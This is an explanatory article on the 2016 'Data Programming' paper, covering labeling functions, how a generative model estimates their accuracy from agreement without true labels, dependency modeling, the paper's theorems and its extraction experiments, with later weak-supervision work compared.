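# "Data Programming: Creating Large Training Sets, Quickly" (Ratner, De Sa, Wu, Selsam and Ré, 2016)

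## Labeling functions and the shortage of training labels

Data programming is a method for producing training data for machine learning. People write short programs, called labeling functions, that each label many examples, instead of labeling the examples one at a time. These programs may make mistakes, so a statistical model estimates how far to trust each one, without using any true answers. A second model then learns from the resulting labels. Alexander Ratner, Christopher De Sa, Sen Wu, Daniel Selsam and Christopher Ré, all then at Stanford University, proposed the method in *Data Programming*. They posted a first version online in May 2016 and presented the paper that December in Barcelona at NIPS, the machine learning conference since renamed NeurIPS.

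The method addresses a shortage of labeled examples for supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning. A supervised learner receives examples with the right answers, or labels, and adjusts a model until its predictions match them. Training a program to find sentences stating that a gene causes a disease requires many sentences that someone has already marked yes or no.

By 2016 labels had become the scarce resource in supervised learning. Much of the work in older systems went into designing features, the measurable properties of an example that a model takes as its input (for a sentence, say, whether the word "causes" stands between the gene and the disease). Deep learning methods such as long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read text word by word, find useful features by themselves, but they need large labeled sets. Most supervised methods need on the order of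 1/ε² labeled examples to bring their expected loss down to ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the loss takes about four times as many labels. On their conference poster, Ratner and colleagues called hand labeling "prohibitively expensive, slow, and brittle". It is brittle because requirements can change after the labeling has begun. If a team decides halfway through that "raises the risk of" no longer counts as causing, someone has to recheck the sentences already labeled.

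Labels are most expensive when only experts can provide them. Few people can tell whether a sentence in a genetics paper asserts a causal link, and their other work limits the time they have for labeling. In the NIPS reviews of *Data Programming* (2016), Reviewer 1, who works in healthcare, described the same problem with doctors. Much of the knowledge is in their heads, the reviewer wrote, and having them label records is very expensive and does not scale. Existing records cannot easily replace expert labels. The reviewer gave the example of a "smoking status" field, which looks reliable but often is not, because of where it appears in the software and how staff fill it in.

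### Earlier ways around hand labeling

The closest predecessor of data programming is distant supervision, which labels text automatically by matching it to facts in a database. In *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data*, Mintz, Bills and colleagues (2009) took 1.8 million facts from Freebase, a large public database, while the standard hand-labeled collections of the time had about 17,000 instances. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both entities in a fact and used these sentences as training data for the relation between them. The resulting classifier extracted 10,000 facts, of which about two in three were correct (67.6% precision).

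Distant supervision can mislabel a sentence that mentions two things without stating how they are related. Freebase records that France contains Nantes, so a sentence about the Edict of Nantes and the Protestants of France is labeled as an example of containment. Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often this happens by checking 100 matches for each of three relations in two collections. In the New York Times, 31% of the matches did not express the relation. For Wikipedia they give 13%, although their figures for the three relations (20%, 20% and 10%) average nearer 17%. The rate is higher in news because stories mention people and their countries together without discussing citizenship. Distant supervision also requires a database of relevant facts, which may not exist for a new or narrow question.

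Another approach is to use many cheap human labelers and correct for their mistakes. The statistics behind it are older than crowdsourcing. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, studied errors in patient records and showed how to estimate each observer's error rate even when the patient's true response is not available. Ratner and colleagues build on this idea, and they regard the simplest version of their own model, in which labelers err independently, as equivalent to the basic crowdsourcing model. Crowdsourcing still requires a person to look at every example, and usually several people do. It is also logistically difficult with protected health information, as *Weakly supervised classification of aortic valve malformations using unlabeled cardiac MRI sequences* points out.

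*Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training* (Blum and Mitchell, 1998) proposed co-training, which supplements a small hand-labeled set with unlabeled examples. It needs two separate views of each example, each enough to classify it. For a web page, these might be the words on the page and the words in links that point to it. A separate classifier learns from each view, and each then labels new examples for the other to learn from. The method still needs some hand labels to start with, and a single sentence about a gene does not obviously split into two such views.

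Many people wrote labeling rules. Ratner's group and its collaborators had done so in several systems for extracting facts from text, arranging the rules in a fixed order and keeping the first label that any rule gave. Ratner and colleagues call this if-then-return and use it as the baseline in their experiments. One of their test problems comes from a system for finding interacting genes, which Mallory, Zhang and colleagues described in *Large-scale extraction of gene interactions from full-text literature using DeepDive* (2015). Mallory's team marked a pair of genes as true if either of two databases listed it with suitable evidence. They marked a pair as false if a database of non-interacting pairs listed it, and did the same for a random 8% of the pairs for which they had no evidence of interaction. This gave 42,736 true and 65,606 false examples and left about 1.6 million unknown. The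 team then tuned the system by hand, reading 200 of its outputs in each round and revising the features and training labels before running it again.

When two rules in an if-then-return script disagree, the earlier one always determines the label, so whoever writes the script has to decide which rule comes first. Ratner and colleagues report that tuning often took domain experts weeks or more. Because the script stops at the first label, it also treats an example that five rules support the same as one that a single rule supports.

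### What a labeling function is

Data programming keeps the rules and drops the order. Let X be the set of examples. A labeling function is a map

λ: X → {−1, 0, 1}

where 1 stands for the positive class, −1 for the negative class, and 0 means that the function abstains, giving the example no label. (The paper deals with two-class problems throughout.) A user writes some number m of these functions, so that every example x receives a list of m votes, λ(x) = (λ₁(x), …, λₘ(x)), and many of the entries may be 0. Nothing in the definition requires a function to be accurate, or to vote often. Its body can be anything that a computer can run, such as a database lookup, a text pattern, a weak classifier or the stored answers of a crowd worker.

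Ratner and colleagues illustrate this with the gene and disease problem. Given a sentence that mentions one of each, the task is to decide whether it states that the gene causes the disease. "Gene A causes disease B" belongs to class 1. Their imagined user writes three functions:

- λ₁ looks up the pair in a database of known relations and returns 1 if the pair is there, otherwise 0. This is distant supervision in its plain form.
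- λ₂ searches the words between the gene and the disease for "not cause" and returns −1 if it finds them, otherwise 0.
- λ₃ is a hybrid. It returns 1 if the words in between include "associated" and a second database lists the pair, otherwise 0.

Each of the three can vote for only one class. λ₁ never returns −1, which is sensible, since a pair may be missing from a database simply because nobody has entered it. The authors describe λ₁ as labeling a few examples with relatively high accuracy and λ₂ as labeling many more with lower accuracy. A pattern as narrow as "not cause" seems unlikely to match that many examples, but the functions are only illustrations.

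The table shows how the labeling functions vote on five invented sentences. In this example, both databases list gene A with disease B, and neither lists gene C with disease D. The last column is included for the reader, and the method does not use it.

| | Sentence | λ₁ | λ₂ | λ₃ | True class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gene A causes disease B. | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Gene A is associated with, and causes, disease B. | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
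| 3 | Gene A did not cause disease B in this family. | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | Gene A is unrelated to disease B. | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | Gene C leads to disease D. | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Three statistics summarize such a table. Coverage is the share of examples with at least one vote, here four out of five, or 80%. Overlap is the share with more than one vote, here 40% (sentences 2 and 3). Conflict is the share whose votes disagree, here 20% (sentence 3).

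An if-then-return script that begins with λ₁ gives sentence 3 the wrong label, and one that begins with λ₂ gives it the right label. Data programming passes both votes to a generative model, which weighs them by each function's estimated accuracy. Sentence 4 is harder because only λ₁ votes on it. The paper's poster uses nearly the same sentence to show how a database lookup goes wrong. A model of the votes can at most attach less confidence to the label, but the user can do better by writing a fourth function that looks for "unrelated". Sentence 5 receives no votes, so it adds nothing to the training set.

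### Hand labels, crowd workers and features

Labeling functions are formally more general than hand labels, because any hand label can be written as a function that returns the annotator's answer for that example and 0 for all others. In practice, a function can label another million examples with only more computing time, and its author can edit it when the definition of the task changes. But a function also repeats its errors. λ₁ will mislabel every sentence that denies a listed relation, whereas a tired annotator's mistakes are more scattered. Repeated errors are dangerous because a model can learn them as if they were real patterns, and Ratner and colleagues acknowledge the common view that deep networks are prone to overfit the biases of imperfect rules.

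Research on crowdsourcing usually assumes many labelers who each see a small part of the data, while Ratner and colleagues assume a few labeling functions that each label a large part. Not all of their applications fit this description well. In the gene-interaction task, seven functions together covered only 7.70% of the candidates. That was still about 129,000 labeled examples, or more than 18,000 per function on average, which is more than most crowd workers would label. Labeling functions are also less independent than crowd workers, since one person may write several functions around the same database or phrase. The paper's method therefore lets users declare these dependencies.

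The comparison with features is more contentious. Ratner and colleagues had seen users struggle to choose features, and they attributed this to the lack of a direct test of a feature's quality. How much a feature helps depends on the training set and the model's statistical properties. A labeling function can be judged more simply, by whether it labels correctly. A biologist can check this by reading some of the sentences it votes on, without knowing anything about the model.

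This helps someone writing one function, but it helps less in assembling a good set, because a tenth accurate rule that votes on the same sentences as the first nine adds little. In *Data Programming With DDLite*, Ehrenberg, Shin and colleagues (2016) describe hackathons they held in which 10 biomedical researchers wrote labeling functions for chemicals, diseases and anatomical terms. They identify writing diverse rules as a main challenge.

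"Data Programming" stressed that participants in its disease-tagging hackathon did no feature engineering. Reviewer 2 for NIPS found this slightly misleading, since the labeling functions are themselves hand-designed features, "just very good ones". The reviewer seems right about the human effort involved. An engineer could feed the text pattern in λ₂ to a classifier as an input, and writing the pattern would take the same expertise.

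Labeling functions and features are used differently in learning, though. For example, if a feature records that the words "not cause" occur between the gene and the disease, a classifier needs labeled examples to learn whether the phrase counts for or against a causal claim, and how strongly. A labeling function based on the same phrase already counts it against the claim, because its author wrote −1. Its reliability is still unknown, but data programming estimates that from unlabeled data. So a user without labels can start from labeling functions but not from features alone.

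The labeling functions also determine only the training labels, not the inputs to the end model, which is the classifier trained on those labels. In the paper's experiments, these inputs were hand-tuned features in some cases and features learned by an LSTM in others. *Medical device surveillance with electronic health records* describes a clinical system whose labeling functions use section headings and tags for negated or historical statements, so that a complication listed under "Past Medical History" does not count as a present one. The end model receives the original text and the imperfect labels, and learns to pick up the same information from the wording.

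After training, the end model can be used without the functions or their databases. It can classify sentence 5 in the table, even though all three functions abstain on it. Whether it classifies the sentence correctly depends on how much "leads to" resembles the wording of the labeled sentences.

Reviewer 2 also asked whether the hackathon's participants would have done as well by spending their eight hours on hand labeling. The 2016 paper does not make this comparison. In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2019) later compared writing labeling functions with seven hours of hand labeling, and reported that the functions produced better models.

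## Estimating accuracy without true answers

Once the labeling functions have voted, the generative model turns each list of votes into a probability for the true class. Ratner and colleagues start with a version in which the functions make their mistakes independently. Function λᵢ votes on an example with probability βᵢ (its coverage), and a vote is correct with probability αᵢ (its accuracy). The two classes are equally common. If Λ is the list of votes and Y the true class, the probability of the two together is

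μ(Λ, Y) = ½ ∏ᵢ [ βᵢαᵢ·1{Λᵢ = Y} + βᵢ(1 − αᵢ)·1{Λᵢ = −Y} + (1 − βᵢ)·1{Λᵢ = 0} ]  (1)

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so each function contributes exactly one of its three terms. A function with coverage 0.4 and accuracy 0.9 votes correctly on 36% of examples, votes wrongly on 4% and abstains on 60%.

Anyone can count a function's coverage from its votes, but its accuracy depends on the hidden class. The method therefore looks for the values of α and β that make the observed votes as probable as possible. For each example x in the unlabeled set S, it adds up the probabilities of the votes under both possible classes:

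(α̂, β̂) = argmax Σₓ log [ μ(λ(x), 1) + μ(λ(x), −1) ]  (2)

No true label appears in this formula.

### Why agreement reveals accuracy

Two labeling functions that guess at random agree on half of the examples they both label. They agree more often if they are usually right and their mistakes are unrelated, because both tend to choose the true class. The amount by which their agreement exceeds one half is therefore evidence of their accuracy.

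Three independent functions, F, G and H, might have accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong, so F and G would agree on 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the examples on which both vote. F and H would also agree on 66%, and G and H on 58%.

These three rates are enough to recover the accuracies. A function's edge is defined here as twice its accuracy minus one, so a coin flip has an edge of 0 and a perfect function has an edge of 1. If the functions' errors are independent, twice the agreement rate of two functions minus one equals the product of their edges. The products here are 0.32 for F and G, 0.32 for F and H, and 0.16 for G and H. Multiplying the two products that involve F and dividing by the third gives 0.64, which is the square of F's edge, so F has an edge of 0.8 and an accuracy of 0.9. The same steps give an accuracy of 0.7 for both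 G and H. Two functions would not be enough, because there would be only one agreement rate and two unknown accuracies.

The square root also has a negative solution. Functions with accuracies of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3 would agree with each other exactly as often as F, G and H do, so we could not tell the two cases apart from unlabeled data, however much we had. Ratner and colleagues exclude the negative solution by assuming that every function is more accurate than chance.

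This arithmetic only illustrates why the problem has a solution. The 2016 paper solves equation 2 by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in many small steps, each based on a little of the data. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) built a method on the three-way calculation. Their method recovered the parameters 170 times faster on average than earlier methods, and the end models were as good or better.

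In the NIPS reviews, Reviewer 5 asked what happens when the functions are independent but only poor or moderate in accuracy. Part of the answer, from the agreement formula, is that accuracy is hard to estimate when weak functions rarely label the same examples. Two functions with 55% accuracy agree 50.5% of the time, only half a percentage point more than chance, and they need to share about 10,000 examples before the sampling error is that small. In the gene-interaction task, only about 5,900 candidates had more than one vote, spread over 21 pairs of functions.

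### From a conflict to a training label

Suppose that F votes yes on a sentence and G and H vote no, so the majority vote is no. The generative model starts from even odds and multiplies them by a factor for each vote. F is right nine times as often as it is wrong, so its vote multiplies the odds of yes by 9. G and H each multiply them by 3/7. The odds are then 9 × 3/7 × 3/7 = 1.65, and the probability of yes is 0.62. If a fourth function of accuracy 0.7 also voted no, the probability would drop to 0.41. Abstentions don't change the odds, because the term 1 − βᵢ is the same for both classes and cancels.

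The end model then learns from the probability, without any rounding to yes or no. It has features f(x) and weights w, and its score for an example is s = wᵀf(x), where a positive score means yes. Training minimizes the noise-aware loss:

ŵ = argmin (1/|S|) Σₓ E[ log(1 + exp(−wᵀf(x)Y)) | Λ = λ(x) ] + ρ‖w‖²  (3)

The expectation E averages over the two possible classes, using the probabilities from the fitted generative model, and the last term penalizes large weights. For the sentence above, the loss is

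0.62 × log(1 + e⁻ˢ) + 0.38 × log(1 + eˢ)

So the sentence counts as 0.62 of a positive example and 0.38 of a negative one. The loss is lowest, at about 0.66, when the end model also gives yes a probability of 0.62. A score of 3, which corresponds to a 95% probability of yes, gives a loss of about 1.2. If the label were simply yes, the same score would give a loss of only 0.05, and training would push the model towards a certainty that the votes do not support.

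### One accuracy for two classes

Reviewer 2 objected that a single accuracy per function is too coarse, because it is easy to write a function that finds nearly all the positives but also accepts many negatives. For example, a function might vote on every item, labeling 95% of the positives and 40% of the negatives as positive. A negative vote from this function favors the negative class by 12 to 1, but a positive vote favors the positive class by only about 2.4 to 1. With balanced classes, the function's overall accuracy is 77.5%, so equation 1 would count every vote at about 3.4 to 1.

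Accuracy is harder to estimate for one-sided functions, such as λ₁ (only yes) and λ₂ (only no) in the gene and disease example. They disagree on every sentence they both label, however accurate they are. Under Equation 1, two functions that both beat chance cannot always disagree. The gene-interaction task may have had this problem, since more than nine in ten overlaps were conflicts (0.35% of candidates had more than one vote, and 0.32% had conflicting votes).

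The paper's general model can handle both cases. It assigns each combination of votes and class a score, which is a weighted sum of simple quantities called factors, and makes the probability proportional to the exponential of the score:

μ(Λ, Y) = exp(θᵀh(Λ, Y)) / Z

h lists the factors, θ their weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor Y allows one class to be more common than the other. Each function also has four factors: ΛᵢY captures its accuracy, Λᵢ its general lean towards yes or no, Λᵢ² how often it votes, and Λᵢ²Y whether it votes more often on one class. Together, these factors can describe any pattern of votes in which the functions vote independently given the class. Because the model includes Λᵢ²Y, the fact that λ₁ votes at all can count as evidence about the class.

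However, the objection applies again to the model in the 2017 paper on Snorkel, the open-source system for data programming. Ratner and colleagues used factors only for whether a function votes, whether its vote matches the class, and whether two functions' outputs match, so each function has a single accuracy.

### When functions are not independent

Now suppose H is an accidental copy of G, so the two always agree, and F agrees with each of them 66% of the time, as before. The three-way calculation now estimates that G and H are 100% accurate and F is 66% accurate. When F votes yes and the other two vote no, the model gives yes a probability of 0. The correct probability is 0.79, because G and H should count as one vote.

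In the 2016 paper, users can declare such relations in a dependency graph with four types of link. Each link adds factors to the general model, as shown in this table (the examples are invented).

| Type | Relation between λᵢ and λⱼ | Example | Added factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | They usually give the same output | One searches a sentence's words, the other their dictionary forms | 1{Λᵢ = Λⱼ} |
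| Fixing | λⱼ votes only where λᵢ does, and corrects its mistakes | "cause" (yes) and "not cause" (no) | −1{Λᵢ = 0, Λⱼ ≠ 0} and 1{Λᵢ = −Y, Λⱼ = Y} |
| Reinforcing | λⱼ votes only where λᵢ does, and supports its correct votes | "associated", and "associated" plus a database match | −1{Λᵢ = 0, Λⱼ ≠ 0} and 1{Λᵢ = Y, Λⱼ = Y} |
| Exclusive | They rarely vote on the same example | One reads only titles, the other only tables | −1{Λᵢ ≠ 0, Λⱼ ≠ 0} |

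A model built from factors like these is called a factor graph. Links between functions make it harder to fit, because Z is a sum over every combination of votes and class, and the 40 functions in the paper's news task give about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ combinations. In the independent model the sum splits into one small piece per function, but the links generally prevent this. Ratner and colleagues therefore use Gibbs sampling, which starts from some combination and repeatedly redraws one vote, or the class, according to its probability given everything else. After enough redraws, the combinations behave like samples from the model. Gradient descent then adjusts θ to narrow the gap between the factors in these samples and the factors when the votes are held at their observed values.

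The Snorkel paper gives an extreme example of what happens when the model leaves out the links between functions. Five functions are identical and no better than a coin flip, and five others are independent and 99% accurate. A model that treats all ten as independent estimates the accuracy of the identical functions at 100% and that of the others at 50%. Five independent functions would be very unlikely to agree on every vote unless they were all tracking the true class, so their agreement raises their estimated accuracy.

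The result in this example is close, though. If the copies are always right, each row of ten votes has a probability of 1 in 64. If the 99% functions are the accurate ones, a typical row has a probability of about 1 in 85, so maximum likelihood selects the wrong answer. Adding a sixth 99% function changes these probabilities to 1 in 128 and about 1 in 90, and maximum likelihood then selects the right answer. A few duplicates among many good, independent functions should do less damage.

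Milder versions of this problem occur in practice. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) describes a collaborator who had paired every function that looked at words with one that looked at their dictionary forms. The two were often identical, and performance dropped significantly.

### Learning the dependencies from the votes

Declaring dependencies raised the F1 score by 2.3 points in one 2016 task. But the Snorkel team stopped asking users to draw dependency graphs by hand, because people without statistical training found the dependencies hard to specify and because the dependencies changed whenever someone edited a labeling function. The dependencies could also vary with the data, since two text patterns may match the same strings in one collection and different strings in another. *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision*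 (2022) likewise attributes the move to automatic methods to the difficulty of specifying dependencies by hand.

Bach and colleagues' replacement method finds correlations from the votes alone. For each function in turn, it models that function's vote given all the other votes, summing over the two possible true classes. A penalty pushes the weight of each possible dependency towards zero, and the method keeps the dependencies whose weights stay above a threshold. Only one vote and the class are uncertain at each step, so the method can sum over all six combinations instead of using Gibbs sampling. With 100 functions and 10,000 examples, selecting the correlations took 15 seconds, while fitting a model with every possible pairwise correlation took about 45 minutes.

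On three extraction tasks, the learned correlations raised F1 by an average of 1.5 points over the independent model. The largest gain, 2.6 points, was in a disease-tagging task with 233 functions, many of which searched the same parts of a disease ontology. In a separate test, Bach and colleagues added copies of a random function to a chemical-disease task. The independent model gave the copies increasing weight, while the model with learned correlations kept them from outvoting the real functions. *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models* (Varma, Sala and colleagues, 2019) improved on this method by up to 4.41 F1 points. Its method separates the correlations explained by the shared true class from the few remaining direct links between functions.

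Modeling more dependencies can make the end model worse. Rühling Cachay, Boecking and Dubrawski (2021), in *Dependency Structure Misspecification in Multi-Source Weak Supervision Models*, wrote 135 functions for movie reviews and 85 for short biographies, each triggered by a word or a pair of words. They used the true labels to pick the dependencies with the strongest evidence, which should have favored modeling them. Including the strongest few helped the movie task by less than half a point. Including more than a handful lowered the end models' ROC-AUC (a measure of how well a classifier ranks positives above negatives) by up to 8 points compared with ignoring dependencies. Bach and colleagues' automatic selection also hurt performance. These results contradict the Snorkel paper's statement that modeling accuracies and correlations "will not hurt predictive performance".

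Rühling Cachay and colleagues suspect that their labeling functions were close to independent, and they note that complex models need more data. They advise starting with a model that ignores dependencies between the functions and comparing it with others on a small hand-labeled set. That is sensible, but it means the approach no longer works entirely without true answers.

Dependencies mattered much more when the voters were language models. In *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) had six models, including two Claude and two Llama models, judge relevance, toxicity and summaries. Weighting the judges as if they were independent improved accuracy over a majority vote by 1 to 3 points. Allowing for correlations that differ by class added another 7 or 8. The results may differ from those for the movie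 reviews because six judges form only 15 pairs and each judge voted on every item, whereas 135 word-based functions form 9,045 pairs, many of which rarely vote together.

When the assumptions fail, the label probabilities can be misleading as well. *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which only 60% of the labels with predicted probabilities above 0.9 are correct. Its method finds the lowest and highest average label probability for a group of examples, across all label distributions consistent with the votes and with estimated limits on the functions' errors. The width of that interval shows how much uncertainty the votes leave.

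### When weighting beats a majority vote

This modeling is worthwhile only if it beats counting votes equally. The Snorkel paper measures the difference as the share of examples that only the weighted vote gets right, minus the share that only the majority vote gets right. This difference depends mainly on vote density, the average number of votes per example.

At low density, most examples have one vote or none, so weighting has few conflicts to resolve. The largest possible average gain from weighting shrinks with the square of the density, so halving the number of votes cuts it to about a quarter. At high density, a majority vote is already nearly optimal if the functions are independent and better than chance on average, because their errors cancel out. Weighting helps most at medium density, where many examples have a few conflicting votes, as with F, G and H.

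Across five applications, weighting improved label accuracy by 0.1 to 7.0 points. The last column of the table separately compares end models trained on the generative model's labels with end models trained on an unweighted average of the votes.

| Application | Votes per example | Gain in label accuracy (points) | Gain in end model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 2.3 | 7.0 | 5.0 (AUC) |
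| Chemicals causing diseases | 1.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 (F1) |
| Married couples in the news | 1.4 | 4.4 | 1.4 (F1) |
| Pain in health records | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.5 (F1) |
| Chemical reactions | 1.2 | 0.1 | 5.5 (F1) |

Density is only a rough guide, since the last two applications have the same density but very different gains in label accuracy. Snorkel therefore used a finer rule, which uses the votes to estimate how often weighting could overturn a wrong majority. For chemical reactions, the estimated gain from weighting was at most 0.3 points, so Snorkel used a majority vote instead, which made each run up to 1.8 times faster.

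Yet chemical reactions also show the largest gain in the end model. One possible reason is that only 4.1% of the candidates in that task were positive, so changes among the positives barely affect overall label accuracy but strongly affect F1. Another is that the end model is trained on probabilities. Even when weighting doesn't change the winning label, it can give a candidate's only vote more influence on training if that vote comes from a reliable function than if it comes from an unreliable one.

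## What the paper proved and what its experiments showed

Ratner and colleagues proved two theorems about how quickly accuracy estimates based on agreement between labeling functions improve as the data grows. Theorem 1 applies to labeling functions that err independently. Under its premises, error falls with the number of unlabeled examples at the same rate as it falls with labeled examples in supervised learning. The number of labeling functions can stay fixed, whereas in the crowdsourcing theory used for comparison, the number of workers grows without limit.

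### Theorem 1 and its premises

Let m be the number of functions, |S| the number of unlabeled examples and ε the target error. If m is at least 2,000 and

|S| ≥ (356/ε²) log(m/(3ε))

then fitting the generative model and the end model by stochastic gradient descent gives

E‖α̂ − α\*‖² ≤ mε²

E‖β̂ − β\*‖² ≤ mε²

E[l(ŵ) − min l(w)] ≤ χ + ε/(27ρ)

The stars mark the true accuracies and coverages. The squared errors are summed over m functions, so the typical error in one function's accuracy is at most about ε. The last line bounds how much worse the end model is than the best linear model with the same features, where l is the expected loss on true labels. ρ is the penalty on large weights, as in the noise-aware loss, and χ is the error left over from training the end model.

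The theorem has four premises:

- **The model is right.** For some values of α and β, equation 1 gives the exact probability of every combination of votes and class.
- **The functions are good.** Every accuracy lies between 0.8 and 0.9, and every coverage between 0.3 and 0.5.
- **The votes contain everything the features reveal about the class.** In symbols, y ⊥ f(x) | λ(x): among examples with the same votes, the features say nothing more about the class.
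- **The end model trains well.** Its expected noise-aware loss is within χ of the minimum.

The proof has to show that gradient descent does not settle on the wrong accuracies. This cannot happen if the votes almost always determine the class, because the likelihood then has a single peak. Each step uses a new example and, on average, moves the estimate towards the peak. A smaller ε requires smaller steps, and therefore more examples. Once the estimated accuracies are close to the true ones, the label probabilities are also close to their true values, and the premise about features means that these probabilities can be used in place of true labels.

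### How far the premises fit the experiments

The votes can only settle nearly every class if there are many of them. In the appendix, Ratner and colleagues give the number of functions this takes:

m ≥ [9.34 artanh(γₘₐₓ) / (βₘᵢₙγₘᵢₙ³)] log(24m/βₘᵢₙ)

Here γ is a function's edge, which is twice its accuracy minus one. With the stated ranges, the smallest m that satisfies the condition is about 1,890, which the main text rounds up to 2,000. Reviewer 2 remarked that this seemed like a lot. The experiments used between 7 and 146 functions. Even if every function had the highest permitted accuracy and coverage, m would still have to be nearly 400.

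With 2,000 functions that each vote on at least 30% of examples, the average example gets at least 600 votes, each at least 80% likely to be right. A simple majority would almost never be wrong, so the theorem's guarantee applies where weighting the votes is least necessary.

For 2,000 labeling functions and ε = 0.01, the bound also requires about 39.5 million unlabeled examples. The largest training set in the paper, for the news task, had 2.03 million labeled examples, drawn from about 6.9 million candidates.

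Ratner and colleagues call the ranges for accuracy and coverage arbitrary but roughly consistent with their experience, yet their own statistics don't fit the coverage range. In the news task, 40 functions together covered 29.39% of the candidates, so no single function reached the 30% minimum, and the seven gene-interaction functions covered far less. Lowering the minimum to 5% would raise the required number of functions to about 15,000. Reviewer 4 wondered how well the method would work when experts could not write functions within these ranges. We can't tell from the theorem, because its conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the method may work well outside them.

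Theorem 2 extends the result to dependent functions. The general factor model must be right for some θ within a known set, and labeled samples would have to be enough to estimate θ at the usual rate. The votes must also leave little doubt about the class, even when someone interprets them with the wrong parameters. The required number of examples is

|S| ≥ (2/(c²ε²)) log(2‖θ₀ − θ\*‖²/ε)

where θ₀ is the starting guess and c reflects how much each labeled sample would reveal about θ. The rate is again 1/ε². But the average remaining uncertainty about the class can be at most c/M, where M is the number of factors, so a richer model needs more decisive votes. The proof also assumes exact samples from the model, while Gibbs sampling provides approximate ones.

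### What the end model can learn beyond the votes

The premise about features conflicts with the reason for training an end model. In the earlier gene and disease example, "Gene A causes disease B" and "Gene A is unrelated to disease B" receive the same votes. If the premise held, their wording would give no clue to which one is true. Nor would the wording of a sentence help to label it when every function abstains.

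Reviewer 2 wrote that this assumption "seems rather strong" and asked whether it implied that the functions were equally reliable across all inputs. The reviewer thought this very unlikely in practice and therefore questioned the practical use of the bounds.

The 2017 Snorkel paper contains a counterexample. Ratner and colleagues had 33 functions for finding chemicals that cause diseases, and all of them abstained on the sentence "Myasthenia gravis presenting as weakness after magnesium administration." A neural network trained on the other sentences' labels correctly identified the causal link. The features clearly helped beyond this one sentence, since across four text tasks the end model's recall was on average 43% higher, in relative terms, than the generative model's.

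Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) state the objection precisely in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They write that training a classifier would bring no gain if the weak labels already captured everything the features reveal about the class. They also find that, in a simple example, the error bound of Fu and colleagues counts every unlabeled item as a mistake, which is worse than guessing.

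They replace the premise with one about neighboring examples, such as a film review and its paraphrases. Suppose a rule mislabels a review but many of its paraphrases have correct labels. If a model treats paraphrases alike, copying the mistake would make it get the paraphrases wrong too, so fitting the weak labels pushes it towards the correct label.

Lang and colleagues call the required property expansion. Take any sufficiently large group of correctly labeled examples that the model could get right. If it makes up a share p of all the correctly labeled ones, its neighbors must make up more than cp of the mislabeled ones. For a model that always gives neighbors the same answer, and that fits the weak labels well enough, the bound within each class is

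true error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + e(1 − 3c/2)

where e is the weak labels' error rate. If e is 10%, the model disagrees with 10% of the weak labels and c is 0.8, its true error is at most 8%, which is better than the labels it learned from. Without expansion (c = 0), the limit would be 20%. A similar bound covers examples with no label, provided they have enough neighbors among both the correctly labeled and the mislabeled examples. This second bound includes Blum and Mitchell's co-training result as a special case, and further versions allow models that only usually treat neighbors alike.

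Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude rule. It labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise abstains. They trained a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. The table gives the classifier's highest error in five training runs.

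| True class | Rule's error | Bound, labeled reviews | Classifier's error, labeled reviews | Bound, unlabeled reviews | Classifier's error, unlabeled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 11% | 5% | 4% | 37% | 16% |
| Positive | 33% | 37% | 35% | 33% | 29% |

As the bounds suggested, the classifier corrected most of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. It also did much better than chance on reviews that contained neither word or equal numbers of both. The bounds may be somewhat optimistic, because Lang and colleagues estimated expansion by a random search that could miss the worst group. The choice of end model also matters, because a classifier that only counts words could learn just "incredible" and "horrible", and would then not improve on the rule.

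Theorem 1 shows that the accuracies of labeling functions can be learned without true labels, at the usual statistical rate, when the model is correct and the votes are plentiful. It is a proof of principle, and does not predict how much data a project with 20 labeling functions needs or explain why the end model outperforms its labels.

### Three extraction tasks

Ratner and colleagues tested data programming on three existing systems for extracting relations from text. The news system extracted facts about people and organizations, the genomics system mutations that cause particular symptoms, and the pharmacogenomics system interacting genes. Each system's training labels had originally come from an if-then-return script. The researchers reused the script's rules as labeling functions to produce a second set of labels. They then trained end models on each set and tested them on hand-labeled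 examples that the developers had not seen.

The table lists F1 scores for if-then-return first, then for data programming. Coverage, overlap and conflict are percentages of all candidates. The disease task was new, so it has no baseline script.

| Task | Functions | Labeled examples | Coverage | Overlap | Conflict | F1, hand-tuned features | F1, LSTM features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 40 | 2.03 million | 29.39 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 35.10 → 37.02 | 32.66 → 35.78 |
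| Genomics | 146 | 256,000 | 53.61 | 26.71 | 2.05 | 55.65 → 57.24 | 58.52 → 58.99 |
| Pharmacogenomics | 7 | 129,000 | 7.70 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 57.23 → 60.83 | 37.23 → 42.17 |
| Diseases | 12 | 418,000 | 53.32 | 31.81 | 0.98 | – | – |

Data programming scored higher in all six comparisons. The average gain with hand-tuned features was 2.37 points in the table but 2.34 in the text. Ratner and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so a gain as small as 0.47 points may be noise, and the consistent direction of the six results is better evidence than any single figure.

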